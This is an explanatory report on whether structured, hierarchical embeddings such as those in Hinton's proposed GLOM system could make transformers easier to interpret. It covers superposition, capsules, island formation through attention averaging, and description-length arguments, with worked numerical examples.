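# Structured, Hierarchical Embeddings as a Route to Interpretable Transformers

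## What do a transformer's embeddings contain, and why are they hard to read?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, introduced in 2017, that now underlies most language models and many systems that work with images. It represents each word of a text or patch of an image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it rewrites layer by layer to produce an answer. The embeddings contain whatever the network has computed about its input, but a person reading the numbers learns almost nothing from them. Interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of them. Most researchers in the field search for meaning in finished networks, while some would rather build networks whose embeddings have a readable structure from the start. Geoffrey Hinton's *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) takes the second approach and sketches a vision system whose embeddings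 would show which parts of an image make up which wholes.

### How a transformer makes and changes its vectors

A transformer first splits its input into pieces. A text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks each one up in a learned table that holds one vector per token. An image becomes a grid of small square patches. The simplest way to turn a patch into a vector, which Hinton mentions, is to list its pixel intensities. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels gives 768 numbers, and a learned matrix can convert these to a vector of the length the model uses. Neither the table nor the matrix encodes a piece's position, so the model also combines each vector with a code for position. Each position in the sequence or grid is called a location, and the vector the network holds for one location at one layer is an embedding.

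A typical layer then has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between locations. The network multiplies the embedding at each location by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one location's query with another location's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, gives a score for the pair. A function called softmax turns the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to one, and the query's location receives the weighted sum of the values. If a token's scores for three locations are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of what it receives comes from the first location. Many of these computations, called attention heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The second step applies a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), to each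 location separately. The MLP multiplies the embedding by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the embedding's original size.

Both steps add to the embedding and leave what was there in place. Apart from a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

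new embedding = old embedding + attention output + MLP output,

where the MLP works on the sum of the first two terms. Unroll this over the layers and the embedding at any depth is the input vector plus everything that every earlier layer has added to it. Halfway through a language model, the vector at the word "bank" may therefore hold the identity of the word, its position, its grammatical role, the sense that the context selects and scraps of information from other words, all summed into a single list. Nothing in the design reserves particular entries of the list for particular content.

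### Local and distributed codes

A list with one entry for each thing in the world would be easy for anyone to read. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation, in which each entity has its own unit, or entry in the list. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

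| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Herring | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
| Tuna | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

A reader can identify the animal from the single active unit in the local code, but needs the whole pattern in the distributed code, where an active third unit could mean a gorilla or a tuna. But the distributed code gives similar animals overlapping patterns, so what a network learns about chimpanzees partly carries over to gorillas and not to herrings.

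This distributed code is still fairly legible, because a patient observer could work out that the first two units go with apes, the third with large animals and the fourth with fish. But four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, so they could represent sixteen animals with randomly assigned patterns, and then no single unit would have a recognizable meaning. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, argues that people use the term "distributed representation" for two different strategies. In composition, a few independent features such as "ape" and "large" combine to describe an object. In superposition, many features that seldom or never occur together share the same units. The two strategies trade off against each other because *m* on-off units can store about *m* features that combine freely, or exponentially many that never combine. Composition is easier to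 interpret than superposition because a person can learn the features one at a time.

### More features than dimensions

A transformer's units take continuous values, so *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of embeddings. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout or a clause about music. If several features are present, the embedding is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the embedding with the feature's direction. This works perfectly when the directions are perpendicular. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. If small errors are acceptable, a network can therefore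 store many more features than its embeddings have dimensions, which is called superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest interesting case, three features in two dimensions. Place three arrows of length 1 in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose that only B is present, at strength 1, so the embedding is B itself. Reading B correctly gives 1. Reading A gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, even though A is absent. This false reading is called interference. It does no harm if the next step sets negative numbers to zero, as the ReLU, a common nonlinear function, does. The network can then recover all three features from two numbers without error, provided only one is present at a time. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true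 strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the embedding is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading can distinguish the two cases.

Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of vectors pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

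The same three arrows show why single units are poor guides. The first unit, which is the first coordinate, takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for A, B and C. It responds to all three features, and the second unit responds to two of them. The features have to share units because there are more features than units, and they don't need to be related. Units in real networks also behave this way, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One unit fires for lipstick and wild boars, and another fires for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

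Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for why large models have polysemantic units, despite the idea's popularity. Polysemantic units can also arise when there are enough units for every feature. If two perpendicular features line up with two units and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, although the features are as separate as before. Rotating all of a transformer's embeddings and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them leaves the model's computation unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect single coordinates of its running sum to be meaningful. Polysemantic units can also arise by chance, because the random starting weights can put several features on one unit, and training may leave them there even when other units are free. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of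 these causes contributes in a trained model.

Reading embeddings one coordinate at a time fails whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Anyone who knows the right axes can reverse a rotation without loss, whereas crowded features interfere with each other on any choice of axes.

The toy account assumes that features occur independently and treats overlap between them as noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to store which words occur together in passages of internet text. Overlap between these correlated features could help, because the models arranged words that tend to occur together so that they reinforced one another. Clusters of related meaning also formed. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that language models use the alignment between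 related features to encode how they are related, though its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with human ratings. Concepts in a hierarchy are very strongly correlated, since every dog is a mammal, so their directions are especially unlikely to be perpendicular.

### Three hierarchies that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three structures, and a network could represent one of them well and the others badly.

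A part-whole hierarchy is a tree in which each node is part of the node above it. For example, a nostril is part of a nose, which is part of a face, which is part of a person. The tree is different for every image. In vision, the link between a part and its whole is also spatial. Hinton describes the link between a nose and a face as a transformation between the nose's frame of reference and the face's. This transformation stays the same when the viewer moves.

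An is-a hierarchy ranks concepts from general to specific. A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, in every context. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats this relation as set inclusion, so the set of dogs lies within the set of mammals. Part-whole relations don't work this way, since a nose is not a kind of face. Distributed codes can express is-a relations naturally. Hinton and colleagues proposed splitting the units into one group that has the same pattern for all apes and another that distinguishes one ape from another. The first group is then split again to represent the more general type that apes belong to. More general concepts therefore take fewer units to specify.

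The syntax tree of a sentence groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In "the dog chased the cat", "the cat" is a noun phrase, which joins "chased" to make a verb phrase. Phrases nest across locations like the parts of a face, but what belongs together depends on grammar, and the words alone may not be enough to determine the grouping. For example, "I saw the man with the telescope" has one tree in which I hold the telescope and another in which the man does. The tree for a particular sentence or image is called its parse tree.

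Grouping locations in an image can reveal parts but not categories, and this difference matters for almost everything researchers have tried. The nostril, the nose and the face cover larger and larger sets of patches, so a suitable grouping can reveal all three. But "dog", "mammal" and "animal" cover exactly the same patches, so no grouping can tell them apart. Evidence that a model captures parts is therefore only weak evidence that it captures categories.

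### Hinton's claim

Researchers often use two tools to search trained models for this kind of structure. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's frozen embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them.

Hinton wanted embeddings to be structured by design. His imaginary system, GLOM, would divide each location's embedding into sections, one for each level of the hierarchy, and all the locations that belong to the same part or whole would have nearly the same vector at that level. He did not build GLOM, and he writes at the start of his paper that the paper "does not describe a working system". He thought GLOM's single units might well stay obscure, because a network that has to represent uncertainty cannot just give each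 meaningful variable its own unit. But he expected the islands, his term for sets of locations with nearly identical vectors, to be "trivial to find". From them a person could see how the system was parsing an image, or how a similar model was parsing a sentence. His argument covers part-whole hierarchies and syntax trees, but not is-a hierarchies.

This report examines the claim that if a system like GLOM can be made to work, its shared vectors should make the representations of transformer-like models significantly easier to interpret, in language as well as in vision.

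## How would shared vectors represent the parts and wholes of an image?

A conventional program can parse an image by setting aside a piece of memory for each part it finds and storing pointers there to the part's own parts and to the whole it belongs to. It builds a new tree for each image. A neural network can't do this because what a unit responds to depends on the weights of its connections, which change only slowly, during training. The same units therefore have to represent the tree for a face in one image and the tree for a parked car in the next, though the two trees have different nodes and shapes. Hinton designed GLOM to solve this problem. It replaced capsules, his earlier solution, and his reasons for giving them up explain much of GLOM's design.

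### Capsules and the headlight problem

A capsule is a group of units permanently assigned to represent one type of thing in one region of the image, such as a mouth in the lower left. When a mouth appears there, the capsule becomes active, and its units' activities describe the mouth's position, size, tilt and so on. Most capsules are inactive for any given image. The active ones, joined by the right connections, make up the parse tree. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) compares this to carving a sculpture from a rock, because the network contains every possible node from the start and each image activates only a few.

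A procedure called routing by agreement connects parts to wholes. Each active part capsule predicts the vector of each whole it could belong to by multiplying its own vector by a learned matrix for that whole. Each capsule for a whole then takes a weighted sum of the predictions it receives. At first, a part divides its weight equally among the possible wholes. The procedure then takes the dot product of each prediction with the whole's actual vector, and shifts the part's weight towards the wholes whose vectors it predicted well. After a few rounds, a nose and a mouth in the right positions put most of their weight on the same face capsule, because they predict the same position and tilt for the face.

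Capsules worked on small problems. Sabour and colleagues reached a test error of 0.25 per cent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the errors were 5.2 and 8.1 per cent respectively. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) then gave each capsule a 4 by 4 matrix to represent its object's pose, meaning its position, orientation and size relative to the viewer. They trained this network on photographs of toys from a limited range of angles and tested it on the remaining angles. It misclassified 13.5 per cent of the photographs from new angles, compared with 20 per cent for a convolutional network that did equally well on the familiar angles.

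Hinton writes that capsules did not scale well to larger datasets. The paper he cites for this, *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), argues that hardware and compilers have come to favour a few large standard operations, which makes unusual research ideas hard to explore. The poor scaling may therefore be partly due to the tools. In a talk at Stanford, *Represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton placed capsules somewhere between ideas that work as soon as anyone tries them and ideas that never work. His 2021 paper also identifies a fault in the idea of capsules itself.

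A capsule network has to treat a car headlight and an eye as either the same type of part or different types, and both choices cause problems. If one capsule represents both, its activity doesn't show whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, the network has to learn twice what they have in common, such as that each is usually one of a pair on the front of something. The 2018 model also keeps the parts' predictions fixed while it looks for clusters among them. A circle that might be an eye has no particular orientation, and its place in a face depends on whether it is the left eye or the right, so its one prediction is bound to be poor and can't improve as the network identifies the rest of the face.

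A capsule that could represent any type of part would remove the need to choose. Its pattern of activity would represent the type, and eyes and headlights could have partly overlapping patterns, as similar animals do in a distributed code. But if there were several of these universal capsules, they would all start out the same, so there would be no reason to assign the face to one and the car to another rather than the reverse. Hinton avoids this problem by giving every location its own universal capsule at every level of the hierarchy. A patch on a nose then constructs its own copy of the face vector and doesn't have to find the right capsule for its face. He calls this arrangement "profligate" and defends it by analogy with biology, where every cell in the body carries the whole genome, including the instructions for organs it will never be part of, and cells of the same organ have similar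 patterns of gene expression.

### Columns and levels

Hinton calls the stack of vectors at one location a column, and suggests about five levels. For a patch of image inside someone's nostril, the vectors might represent the nostril, the nose, the face, the person and the party the person is at. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into 16 by 16 patches, has 196 locations, so with five levels GLOM would hold 980 vectors. Because the number of levels is fixed, only part of a deep hierarchy fits at once. To represent the details of an iris, the system would have to remap the world onto its levels, perhaps moving the face up to the level the scene had occupied.

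Two neural networks link each pair of adjacent levels. A bottom-up network takes the vector of a part and predicts the vector of the whole, and a top-down network does the reverse. Every column uses the same networks, so what GLOM learns about nostrils in one corner of an image applies at every location. These networks need several layers because each vector encodes a pose as well as a type, and the bottom-up network must compute, for example, the pose of a nose from the pose of a nostril. A small convolutional network produces the lowest-level vector at each location from the surrounding pixels.

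Hinton uses colour to explain how a patch of nose and a patch of mouth can have the same vector at the level of the whole face. If some parts of an object are pale green and others are mauve, each part has one colour, but the object as a whole has the compound colour "pale-green-or-mauve" at every location it occupies. In the same way, a face has one compound shape, and every location on the face can carry a description of it.

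### One update

GLOM treats a still image as a video in which every frame is the same. At each frame it replaces every vector with a weighted average of four contributions. For the vector at the level of noses and mouths, at a location on someone's nose, they are:

1. the bottom-up prediction, which starts from the nostril vector at the same location and gives a nose in a certain pose;
2. the top-down prediction, which starts from the face vector at the same location and also gives a nose if the location is near the middle of the face;
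3. the vector's own previous value;
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, weighted by attention.

If L_x is the vector at level L and location x, the update is

new L_x = a · (bottom-up prediction) + b · (top-down prediction) + c · L_x + d · Σ_y w_xy L_y,

where a, b, c and d sum to one. Hinton expected their balance to shift as GLOM settled on an interpretation. At the start only the bottom-up prediction is worth much, because the higher levels have not yet received any information. Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022), in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, built a highly simplified version with two levels and used such a schedule for the lower one. Apart from a constant share for the previous value, the first step took everything from below, the middle step took equal amounts from below and above, and the last step took everything from above.

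The fourth contribution is the only one that moves information between locations. Its weights are

w_xy = exp(β L_x·L_y) / Σ_z exp(β L_x·L_z),

where the sum runs over all the locations z that x attends to. The number β controls how sharply attention favours similar vectors. At β = 0 every location gets the same weight, and as β grows nearly all the weight goes to the best matches. Hinton suggests that β could rise while GLOM settles, so that attention is broad at first and selective at the end.

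This is the softmax attention of a standard transformer without the three learned matrices, so the vector L_x acts as its own query, key and value. To see why this might be enough, suppose a smudge in an image could be a mouth. A nose in the right place above it would support that reading. In an ordinary transformer, the mouth's location would need to send out a query for a nose in a particular pose, calculated from the mouth's pose, and the nose's location would need to return a value adjusted for its own pose. An eye would also be good evidence, but it would need a different query and perhaps a separate attention head, as would every other pair of parts that can support each other.

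In GLOM, the possible mouth and the possible nose each predict the face they would belong to. If they are parts of one face, the two predictions are nearly the same vector, which a single dot product can check. Culp and colleagues point out that this also saves computation. Comparing 100 parts directly requires a change of coordinates for each of about 10,000 ordered pairs. If every part predicts its whole, 100 changes of coordinates are enough, and the 10,000 remaining comparisons are simple dot products. Computer vision has long used this strategy, known as a Hough transform, to detect shapes from many weak pieces of evidence. However, the strategy requires an ambiguous part, such as a circle that could be an eye or a wheel, to predict several wholes at once. Whether a vector can hold such a mixture depends on how GLOM represents uncertainty.

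### One face vector, many parts

The top-down network takes two inputs, the face vector and the coordinates of the location. It needs the coordinates because all the locations on a face have the same face vector and every column has the same network, yet the output should be a nose vector at some locations and a mouth vector at others. Researchers call a network of this kind a neural field.

Hinton's slides illustrate shared vectors with a row of pixels whose brightness rises steadily from left to right. The pixel at position x has brightness ax + b. Every pixel can store the same code, (a, b), and a decoder can compute each pixel's brightness from that code and the pixel's position. If the code is (2, 1), the decoder outputs 3, 5, 7 and 9 at positions 1 to 4.

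The network can use a face's pose to predict which part of the face is at each location. Suppose the face vector encodes an upright face that is 20 rows tall and centred at row 30 of the image. A location at row 30 is then at the centre of the face, where the nose is. A location at row 36 is three tenths of a face-height lower, about where the mouth is. If the face were 40 rows tall, the same location would be only 15 hundredths of a face-height below the centre, and the network might predict the bottom of the nose. The network has to learn a function of the face vector and the location that has the same effect as this arithmetic, rather than performing the steps explicitly. Repeated parts make this function only slightly more complicated, even for the hundred legs of a centipede, provided the legs change predictably along the body.

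### How averaging makes islands

The fourth contribution can be worked out by hand if the vectors are short enough. Suppose four locations lie in a row, the first two on one object and the last two on another. Each location has an object-level vector of two numbers and attends to all four locations, including itself, with β set to 5.

For location 1, with vector (1, 0), the dot products with the four vectors are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.3. Multiplying by 5 and taking exponentials gives 148, 90, 1 and 4.5. Dividing by their sum, 244, gives weights of about 0.61, 0.37, 0.004 and 0.02. The average is therefore almost entirely a blend of locations 1 and 2. Here is the result for all four:

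| Location | Vector before | Weight on itself | Weight on its partner | Weight on the other pair | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | (0.95, 0.17) |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.12 | (0.85, 0.32) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 | (0.14, 0.94) |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 | (0.25, 0.87) |

The vectors are forming two islands, one at locations 1 and 2 and the other at locations 3 and 4. The distance between the two vectors in the first island falls from about 0.41 to 0.18, and in the second from about 0.32 to 0.13. The islands stay far apart, with the distance between their midpoints going from 1.10 to 0.96. The vectors at locations 2 and 4, the closest from different islands, move slightly apart, from 0.78 to 0.81.

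With averaging alone, the islands wouldn't last. Repeating the same step on these numbers brings the midpoints within 0.01 of each other after five rounds, and all four locations then belong to one island. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) analyses the same attention rule for vectors of length 1 that change continuously, and finds a similar pattern. Well-separated groups first tighten, then stay almost still for a period that grows exponentially with β, and finally merge two at a time. For almost any starting point, every vector ends up in the same place. Sharp attention can therefore keep islands apart for a very long time, but not permanently. GLOM relies on its bottom-up and top-down predictions to do that. At every step, they bring in fresh evidence from the image that locations 2 and 4 belong to different things.

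The grouping effect also appears in a trained network. *Grounding Everything* (2023) applies a rule much like GLOM's to CLIP, a model of images and their captions. The rule compares image patches through one shared projection instead of separate queries and keys. This links patches from the same meaningful region, and repeating the step produces larger groups.

Storing a copy of the face vector at every location on the face is wasteful once GLOM has settled, but Hinton argues that the copies are useful during the search. GLOM begins with one island per location, and a location on the border between two objects can hold a blend of both object vectors until more evidence arrives. In a space with many dimensions, this blend stays recognisably close to both. Two random vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular in such a space, so their average has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them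 and about 0 with any other random vector. The number of islands can then fall gradually, without a step that fixes the number of objects.

### Reading the tree

Once the vectors have settled, the parse tree is there to be read. Take six locations running down the middle of a portrait, with short vectors again:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object level | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |
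| Part level | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.8, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.5) | (−0.7, 0.6) | (−0.7, 0.6) |

At each level, locations that have the same vector form an island. The object level has two islands, locations 1 to 4 and locations 5 and 6. The part level has three, locations 1 and 2, locations 3 and 4, and locations 5 and 6. Each part belongs to the object whose island contains it, so the tree has one object with two parts and another with one part. If the first object is a face and the second a shirt, the parts might be the nose, the mouth and the collar. Comparing vectors for equality gives the shape of the tree, but naming its nodes takes further work, which affects how interpretable the result would be.

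In a real system the vectors would only be nearly equal, so someone would have to choose how close they must be to count as the same. Regions that share a part vector should mostly nest inside regions that share an object vector without an extra rule. In the purest version of GLOM, the bottom-up network takes input from one location at a time, so two locations with identical part vectors always produce identical predictions for the object. Two similar faces side by side shouldn't merge, because the vectors include the pose and the faces are in different places.

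Islands can represent some things that an ordinary tree of phrases or regions can't. An island doesn't have to be in one piece, so the two visible halves of a dog behind a lamppost can share a vector. Hinton's own example is a sentence in which "slow" and "down" form a single verb with several words between them. But each location can belong to only one thing at each level. Hinton assumes that the visible world is opaque, and when a shop window reflects the street, GLOM would have to switch between the reflection and the goods on display.

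Islands can't separate categories, so Hinton keeps the older idea of distinct groups of units for general and specific types, and places these groups inside each level's section of the vector. Anything the network learned about the values that all birds share would then apply to every bird, unless stronger weights from more specific values overruled it. For example, weights from penguin-specific values would have to overrule what the network had learned about birds flying. The attention rule doesn't produce these groups, and finding them in a vector would be much harder than finding an island.

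### Training, and the danger of collapse

GLOM's main training task is to fill in missing regions of an image. The trainer removes some regions, runs GLOM for a number of steps (about ten in Hinton's account of a toy version), and compares the output with the complete image. The trainer then backpropagates the error through all the steps to adjust the weights. BERT, a transformer for language, learns in much the same way from sentences with missing words. A network that recognises faces can more easily fill a large gap in a face, so the task encourages GLOM to learn about familiar objects.

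Filling the gaps doesn't require islands, however, because a network could do it with a different vector at every location. Hinton therefore adds two regularisers to the training objective. These terms reward agreement between each new vector, which he calls the consensus, and the bottom-up and top-down predictions that went into it. Because the consensus includes an average over similar neighbours, training the predictions to match it teaches the bottom-up network to predict the same face from the nose as from the mouth. This makes the vectors within each island more similar the next time.

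A network rewarded for making its vectors agree can make them all the same, so that they carry no information about the image. This is called collapse. It can happen even when the network must also reconstruct its input, because the vectors can all shrink towards zero, becoming nearly identical, while very large weights in the output stage magnify the tiny differences that remain. The usual protection is contrastive learning, which trains the network to make some pairs of vectors similar and others different. For images, the network commonly learns to produce similar vectors for two crops from the same picture and different vectors for crops from different pictures.

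Hinton objected that matching the vectors of two crops from the same image makes sense only at the level of the scene. If one crop shows a cat and a sofa and the other shows the sofa and a lamp, their object vectors shouldn't be the same just because both crops come from one room. In GLOM, two locations should match at a given level only if they belong to the same thing at that level. There are no labels for this, so attention has to choose which locations to match while the network is still learning. Hinton thought this freedom might reduce the risk of collapse. Two arbitrary crops can never match completely, so in ordinary contrastive learning some error always remains and keeps pushing the vectors towards collapse. A location that can choose which others to match can reach almost perfect agreement, which removes that pressure. He suggested that GLOM might then not need to push any pairs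 of vectors apart.

This is plausible, but it assumes that good islands form before bad ones do, and one large island also gives perfect agreement. Experience so far suggests that collapse into a single island is a serious danger. Modi and Rawat (2026) report in *Modern GLOM* that their earlier implementation of the idea collapsed when they considered several levels of the hierarchy. Regularisers, contrastive learning and reconstructing masked regions all converged too slowly to be practical solutions.

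### What changes in a transformer

If each of GLOM's time steps is redrawn as a layer, the result is a transformer with unusual restrictions:

| | Standard transformer | GLOM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different in every layer | The same at every step |
| Query, key and value | Three learned projections of the embedding | The embedding itself, one level at a time |
| Attention heads | Free to take on any role | One for each level of the hierarchy |
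| Processing within a location | An MLP that acts on the whole embedding | Networks that link adjacent levels only |
| Reach of attention | Usually every location | Nearby locations, with a wider and sparser sample at higher levels |

The islands make the sparse sample possible. Every location on a distant face has a copy of the same face vector, so attention needs to reach only one of them.

Most of these changes restrict what the network can learn to do. A head in an ordinary transformer can learn to move any kind of information between any two locations, and an MLP can combine any information in the embedding. In GLOM, nearly all the information that one location receives about another has to pass through a whole that they might share. This restriction is natural for the parts of a rigid object, but it is less clear that it suits language, where words relate to each other in many ways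 besides belonging to the same phrase. Hinton nevertheless proposed the same changes for BERT, with attention heads assigned to levels and a contrastive term to encourage islands. In Hinton's talk, the fragments of the words "New York" would come to share one vector at a higher level.

Hinton began his 2021 paper as a design document for an implementation, and he concedes that the lack of one raises "serious credibility concerns". Culp and colleagues have since shown that islands form in their two-level version of GLOM, which takes ready-made ellipses as input instead of pixels. In October 2026, Modi and Rawat wrote that an implementation of GLOM "has continued to remain elusive".

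## Why would such structure make a model easier to interpret?

Hinton makes the case for interpretability in a few sentences, and all of it depends on getting GLOM to work. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Once GLOM has settled on an image, its vectors at each level form islands.
2. A person can find the islands without knowing what any single unit represents.
3. The islands show which parts and wholes the model has distinguished.
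4. Seeing those parts and wholes makes the model significantly easier to understand.

Whether islands form is an engineering question. Even in a GLOM that worked, the islands might have blurred edges, have little to do with the model's answers, or be less informative than they look.

### Finding islands without reading units

Hinton expects individual units to be hard to interpret because the network has to represent uncertainty. If an image shows only roughly where a nose is, a single unit that stored the position as a number couldn't also store how uncertain it was. Hinton therefore imagines a larger population of units, each tuned to a broad range of possible poses, whose combined activity describes a probability distribution. The network can then combine several sources of evidence by adding up their contributions. A person reading this code unit by unit would have to work out both the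 underlying variables and how each unit is tuned to them, which Hinton calls "a very interesting open problem".

We can tell which patches belong together by comparing their whole vectors, without knowing what the individual units stand for. If a patch on the nostril and a patch on the bridge of the nose have the same part-level vector, they belong to the same part. Unlike training a probe, this doesn't require anyone to label parts first.

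Comparing embeddings requires a measure of similarity that affects the model's computation. GLOM has one because its attention compares embeddings directly by their dot products. In a standard transformer, the learned query and key matrices may discard a direction in which two embeddings differ greatly, or amplify one in which they barely differ. Those embeddings also mix many kinds of content, so two of them can be close because of position or grammar. In GLOM, each section of the embedding describes only the one thing at that location and level, so a match is easier to interpret.

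Islands also need clear edges. Suppose the vectors in a row of 11 locations turn gradually in a plane, each at 8 degrees to the one before. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so almost any cut-off would treat them as the same, but the two end vectors are 80 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.17. Linking similar neighbours puts all 11 in one island, while requiring every pair in an island to be similar splits the row at arbitrary points. Finding islands is trivial only if the distances within them are much smaller than the distances between them. GLOM's averaging should produce this separation if it has time to settle. Hinton admits that a fast-changing video doesn't allow enough time, and suggests that people have the same trouble. They can't see the shape of an irregular potato thrown in the air so that it spins once or twice a second.

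### A parse with no names

Suppose GLOM has settled on a photograph of a toy truck, cut into 18 patches. Each letter here stands for one part-level vector:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| Middle | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Bottom | A | C | B | B | D | A |

At the object level, all the patches marked B, C or D share one vector, and the patches marked A share another. A reader can easily see from the pattern that there is a background and, in front of it, an object with one large part and two small parts at its lower corners. But the pattern doesn't identify the object, because a pram or a bus could produce the same pattern.

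A person looking at the photograph will probably label B the body and C and D the wheels because they recognise a truck, but the model may not have recognised one. If it has mistaken the truck for a bus, the islands can look the same. Even if it has recognised the truck, the vector at C could represent a wheel, a dark disc or anything that touches the ground, since all three descriptions fit that patch.

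Capsules had the advantage that, once someone had worked out what one stood for, its activity was enough to identify the type of part. GLOM doesn't have these fixed assignments, so a part's type is a pattern over units that also represent every other type. Hinton concedes that knowledge about the shape of a given type of object is no longer held in a small group of units. He is concerned about having to copy that knowledge to every location, but without such a group, a researcher also has no obvious place to look for it.

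The natural way to name a vector is to find similar vectors in other images and see what they have in common. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, similarly named latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's patch embeddings by showing people the five images that most strongly activated a latent, with the active regions highlighted, and asking for a name of one or two words. This would be harder with GLOM, because each vector encodes type and pose together and Hinton sees no need to keep them in separate components. The closest matches to a wheel seen from the side might be plates and clocks seen from the same angle, rather than wheels seen from the front.

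Wittenmayer and colleagues also named latents automatically by matching their directions to words, since CLIP puts images and words in one space. This worked poorly at first for specific latents. The direction for baked potatoes, taken alone, matched "Inspiron", a range of laptops. Adding the direction of its parent, "potatoes", fixed the mistake. A hierarchy can therefore help identify what latents mean, but this method depends on the words CLIP learned from captions. A GLOM trained only to fill in missing patches would have no words to match.

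A tidy group without names can also be misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues found that one autoencoder trained on CLIP put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a single general latent because they share the word "pool". The model does represent these things as similar, but nobody could guess why from the shape of the tree.

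### Choosing the level of detail

If a model's levels are readable, people can choose how much detail to see. For example, an image classifier might assign probabilities of 30 per cent to rose, 30 per cent to tulip and 25 per cent to poppy. No species is a clear winner, but the classifier is 85 per cent confident that the image shows a flower. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) adds up a model's output probabilities in this way along a human-made hierarchy. People can use these totals to distinguish a harmless confusion between two flowers from a confusion between a flower and a motorcycle.

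The hierarchy has to fit the model, though. In one study, most of an image classifier's mistakes did not fit a human hierarchy based on biology and use, because the classifier had learned to group images by visual traits such as colour. GLOM's levels would come from the model itself, so this mismatch couldn't arise in the same way. But each level would also have to mean the same thing in every image. Hinton expects GLOM to move what it represents up or down its levels when it needs finer detail, so a request for "the objects" might return people in one image and eyes in another.

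### Shorter descriptions

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the most precise account of why structure might help. It treats an explanation as a message that conveys a network's embeddings to a friend, and measures the explanation by its description length, the number of bits the message takes. Of two equally accurate explanations, the shorter one counts as better.

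GPT-2, an early language model, has embeddings with 768 entries. At 7 bits per entry, one embedding takes 5,376 bits to describe. A sparse autoencoder with 25,000 latents describes the same embedding with about 65 active latents. Each takes 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to specify which latent it is, so all 65 take about 1,405 bits. However, the reconstruction loses about 7 per cent of the variance.

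The same arithmetic works for islands. Suppose GLOM's object-level vectors have 512 entries and there are 196 locations. Sending every vector at 7 bits per entry takes 702,464 bits. If the vectors form ten islands, it is enough to send ten vectors and a map that assigns each location to one of them:

10 × 512 × 7 + 196 × log₂ 10 ≈ 36,500 bits,

which is about a nineteenth of the original. A person now has ten things to study instead of 196.

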